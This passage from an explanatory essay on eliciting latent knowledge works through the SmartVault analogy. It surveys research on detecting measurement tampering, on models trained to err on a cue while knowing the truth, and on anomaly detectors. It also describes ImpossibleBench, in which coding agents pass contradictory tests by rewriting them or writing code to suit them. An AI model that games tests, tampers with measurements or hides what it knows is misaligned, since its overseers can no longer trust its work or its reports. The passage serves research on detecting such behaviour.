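Researchers can test whether training goes wrong in these ways in practice by building cases where they know the truth. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, with four text datasets, one modelled on the SmartVault. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict these measurements. When all of them are positive, the detector has to determine whether the outcome really occurred or something interfered with the measurements. The team's techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

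Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text, then looked for the right answers in the models' internal activity. They measured the gap between how well one can recover the truth in ordinary contexts and in those with Bob. Their best method, a simple classifier, closed 89 per cent of this gap, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it.

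The second figure matters more to the vault's owner, who can label only the cases that humans understand. The result is encouraging because the classifier worked on harder questions much better than a pure human simulator should. But these models made their mistakes when given a cue and could answer correctly without it, so the right answer was probably already available inside them, and nobody had trained them to hide it.

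Later results on the same kind of model were more mixed. In 2025, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose tested a wide range of detectors that use a model's internal features to flag unusual cases. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that such methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still hoped others would develop practical training methods, further benchmarks and models with deliberately hidden knowledge.

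ImpossibleBench (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so no program could satisfy both. An agent that passed the tests must therefore have broken the instructions, for instance by rewriting the tests or writing code to suit them. Researchers can identify these violations without using a detector, looking inside the model or imagining what a more careful examiner would have found.

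The owner could copy this design by secretly taking the diamond home for a day. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond is in the vault, she knows it is wrong without any inspection, real or imagined. She could use such days for both training and testing. But she would have moved the diamond herself on all of them, so a reporter could learn to recognise her removals without learning to report thefts by the AI.
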